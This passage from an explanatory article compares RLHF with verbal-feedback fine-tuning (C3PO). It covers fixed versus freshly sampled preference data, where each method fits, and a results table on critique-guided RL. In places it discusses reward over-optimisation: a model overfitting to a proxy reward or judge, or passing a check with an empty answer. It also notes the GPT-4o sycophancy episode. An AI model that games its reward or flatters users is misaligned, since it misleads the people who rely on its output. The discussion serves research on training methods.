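Ye and Benton's results show that RLHF can also over-optimise. However, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments in which methods with fixed data deteriorated more than methods that kept sampling new answers. A stronger KL penalty is not a complete solution. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that such penalties do not in general prevent over-optimisation when the data are fixed.

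Training on fresh answers from the current model often gives better results as well. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DPO on a fixed dataset did much worse than DPO on fresh answers, both on tasks with checkable answers and on ordinary chat requests graded by a reward model. DPO on fresh answers also did slightly better than GRPO, so the benefit came from the fresh data and did not require a different loss. Refreshing the data only every few steps still beat the fixed dataset by a wide margin.

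Asghari and colleagues likewise found that updating the model during data collection helped, but their attempts to do this without a reward model were not competitive. C3PO might therefore gain more from fresh pairs if it also used a reward model.

C3PO's short training limits over-optimisation but doesn't remove its cause. The supervised terms protect answers to out-of-scope prompts, but they don't stop the model from overdoing the change on in-scope ones. Stephan and colleagues measured how well answers followed the feedback, not their general quality, so their results can't show whether over-optimisation occurred.

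A version of C3PO that generated new pairs during training could have a natural stopping point. After each short round of training, the current model would answer the in-scope prompts again, and a judge would send only the answers that still broke the rule to be revised. Once the model left emojis out of every email to the boss, there would be no pairs left to train on. With a fixed set, each pass over the data keeps favouring the same revisions. Generating new pairs would take more computation, and the model could over-optimise against the judge. No published work appears to have tested this version.

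### Where each approach works best

RLHF suits broad qualities that people recognise but can't fully describe, such as whether a story is engaging. Ye and Benton's rubrics give some evidence that descriptions miss part of what experts know. A strong model studied the expert's critiques of stories and wrote detailed grading rules for the proxy, but training with these rules recovered at most 35% of the gap after four rounds. Fine-tuning the proxy on thousands of individual critiques recovered 80% to 100% of it. The proxy, Qwen3-8B, may have been bad at applying the rules, but the result is what we would expect if some of the expert's taste appears only across many examples.

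RLHF is also the better choice when many people will use the same model. One rater's odd preference has little effect among thousands of judgements, whereas C3PO would train it into the model. But pooling judgements doesn't help when many users share the same weakness for flattery, as the GPT-4o update showed.

Verbal feedback suits rules that are easy to state and limited in scope. The emoji rule is a good example because the user knows exactly what to change and when, and most raters have no reason to share the preference. Verbal feedback is less suited to a rule like "be less sycophantic". That rule applies almost everywhere, so near-scope prompts add little, and the model must work out when support becomes flattery.

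When a program can check a rule, developers can also use the check as a reward. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) compared DPO and GRPO on precise writing constraints, using the same prompts and checking programs for both. GRPO, which rewards new answers that pass the checks, consistently did better than DPO on fixed pairs. A program can count emojis, so developers could use this kind of reward with C3PO's synthetic prompts. They would still need another measure of quality, because an empty email would pass a no-emoji check.

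### Combining comparisons and words

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to use RLHF to set defaults for everyone, then C3PO to add an adapter for one person's exceptions. OpenAI acknowledged the need for this kind of personalisation after the GPT-4o update, when it wrote that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users and promised them more control over ChatGPT's behaviour.

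A reward model trained on comparisons could also help to build C3PO's data. The language model could write several revisions of each answer, a judge could discard those that ignored the feedback, and the revision that the reward model scored highest among the rest could be kept. This should catch some side effects, such as broken code in a revision that correctly omits explanations. The judge should filter first, because a general reward model might give higher scores to revisions that keep the explanations the user wanted to remove.

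Critiques can also help when scores alone give the model too little to learn from. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collect the model's failed attempts at a prompt and an AI judge's critique of each. The model reads them all and tries again. If the original attempts went badly, a successful new one replaces a failure in the training data. Training also rewards the model for improving its answers this way.

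They trained two models on 7,500 real chat requests and averaged six scores from five benchmarks of chat and writing.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.30 | 53.95 |
| Scores only | 39.94 | 66.97 |
| Scores and critiques | 40.92 | 66.96 |
| Scores, critiques and the model's other attempts | 50.19 | 69.26 |

The full method reached the score-only method's final results in fewer than half as many training steps. Adding critiques alone made almost no difference, and the gains appeared only when the model could also see its other failed attempts and trained on improving them. For Llama, nearly half of the full method's lead over the version that only added critiques came from one of the six scores. Huang and colleagues used an AI judge for both the scores and the critiques, so the experiment shows how the two signals can work together in training, but not how much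 people's comments would add to people's comparisons.
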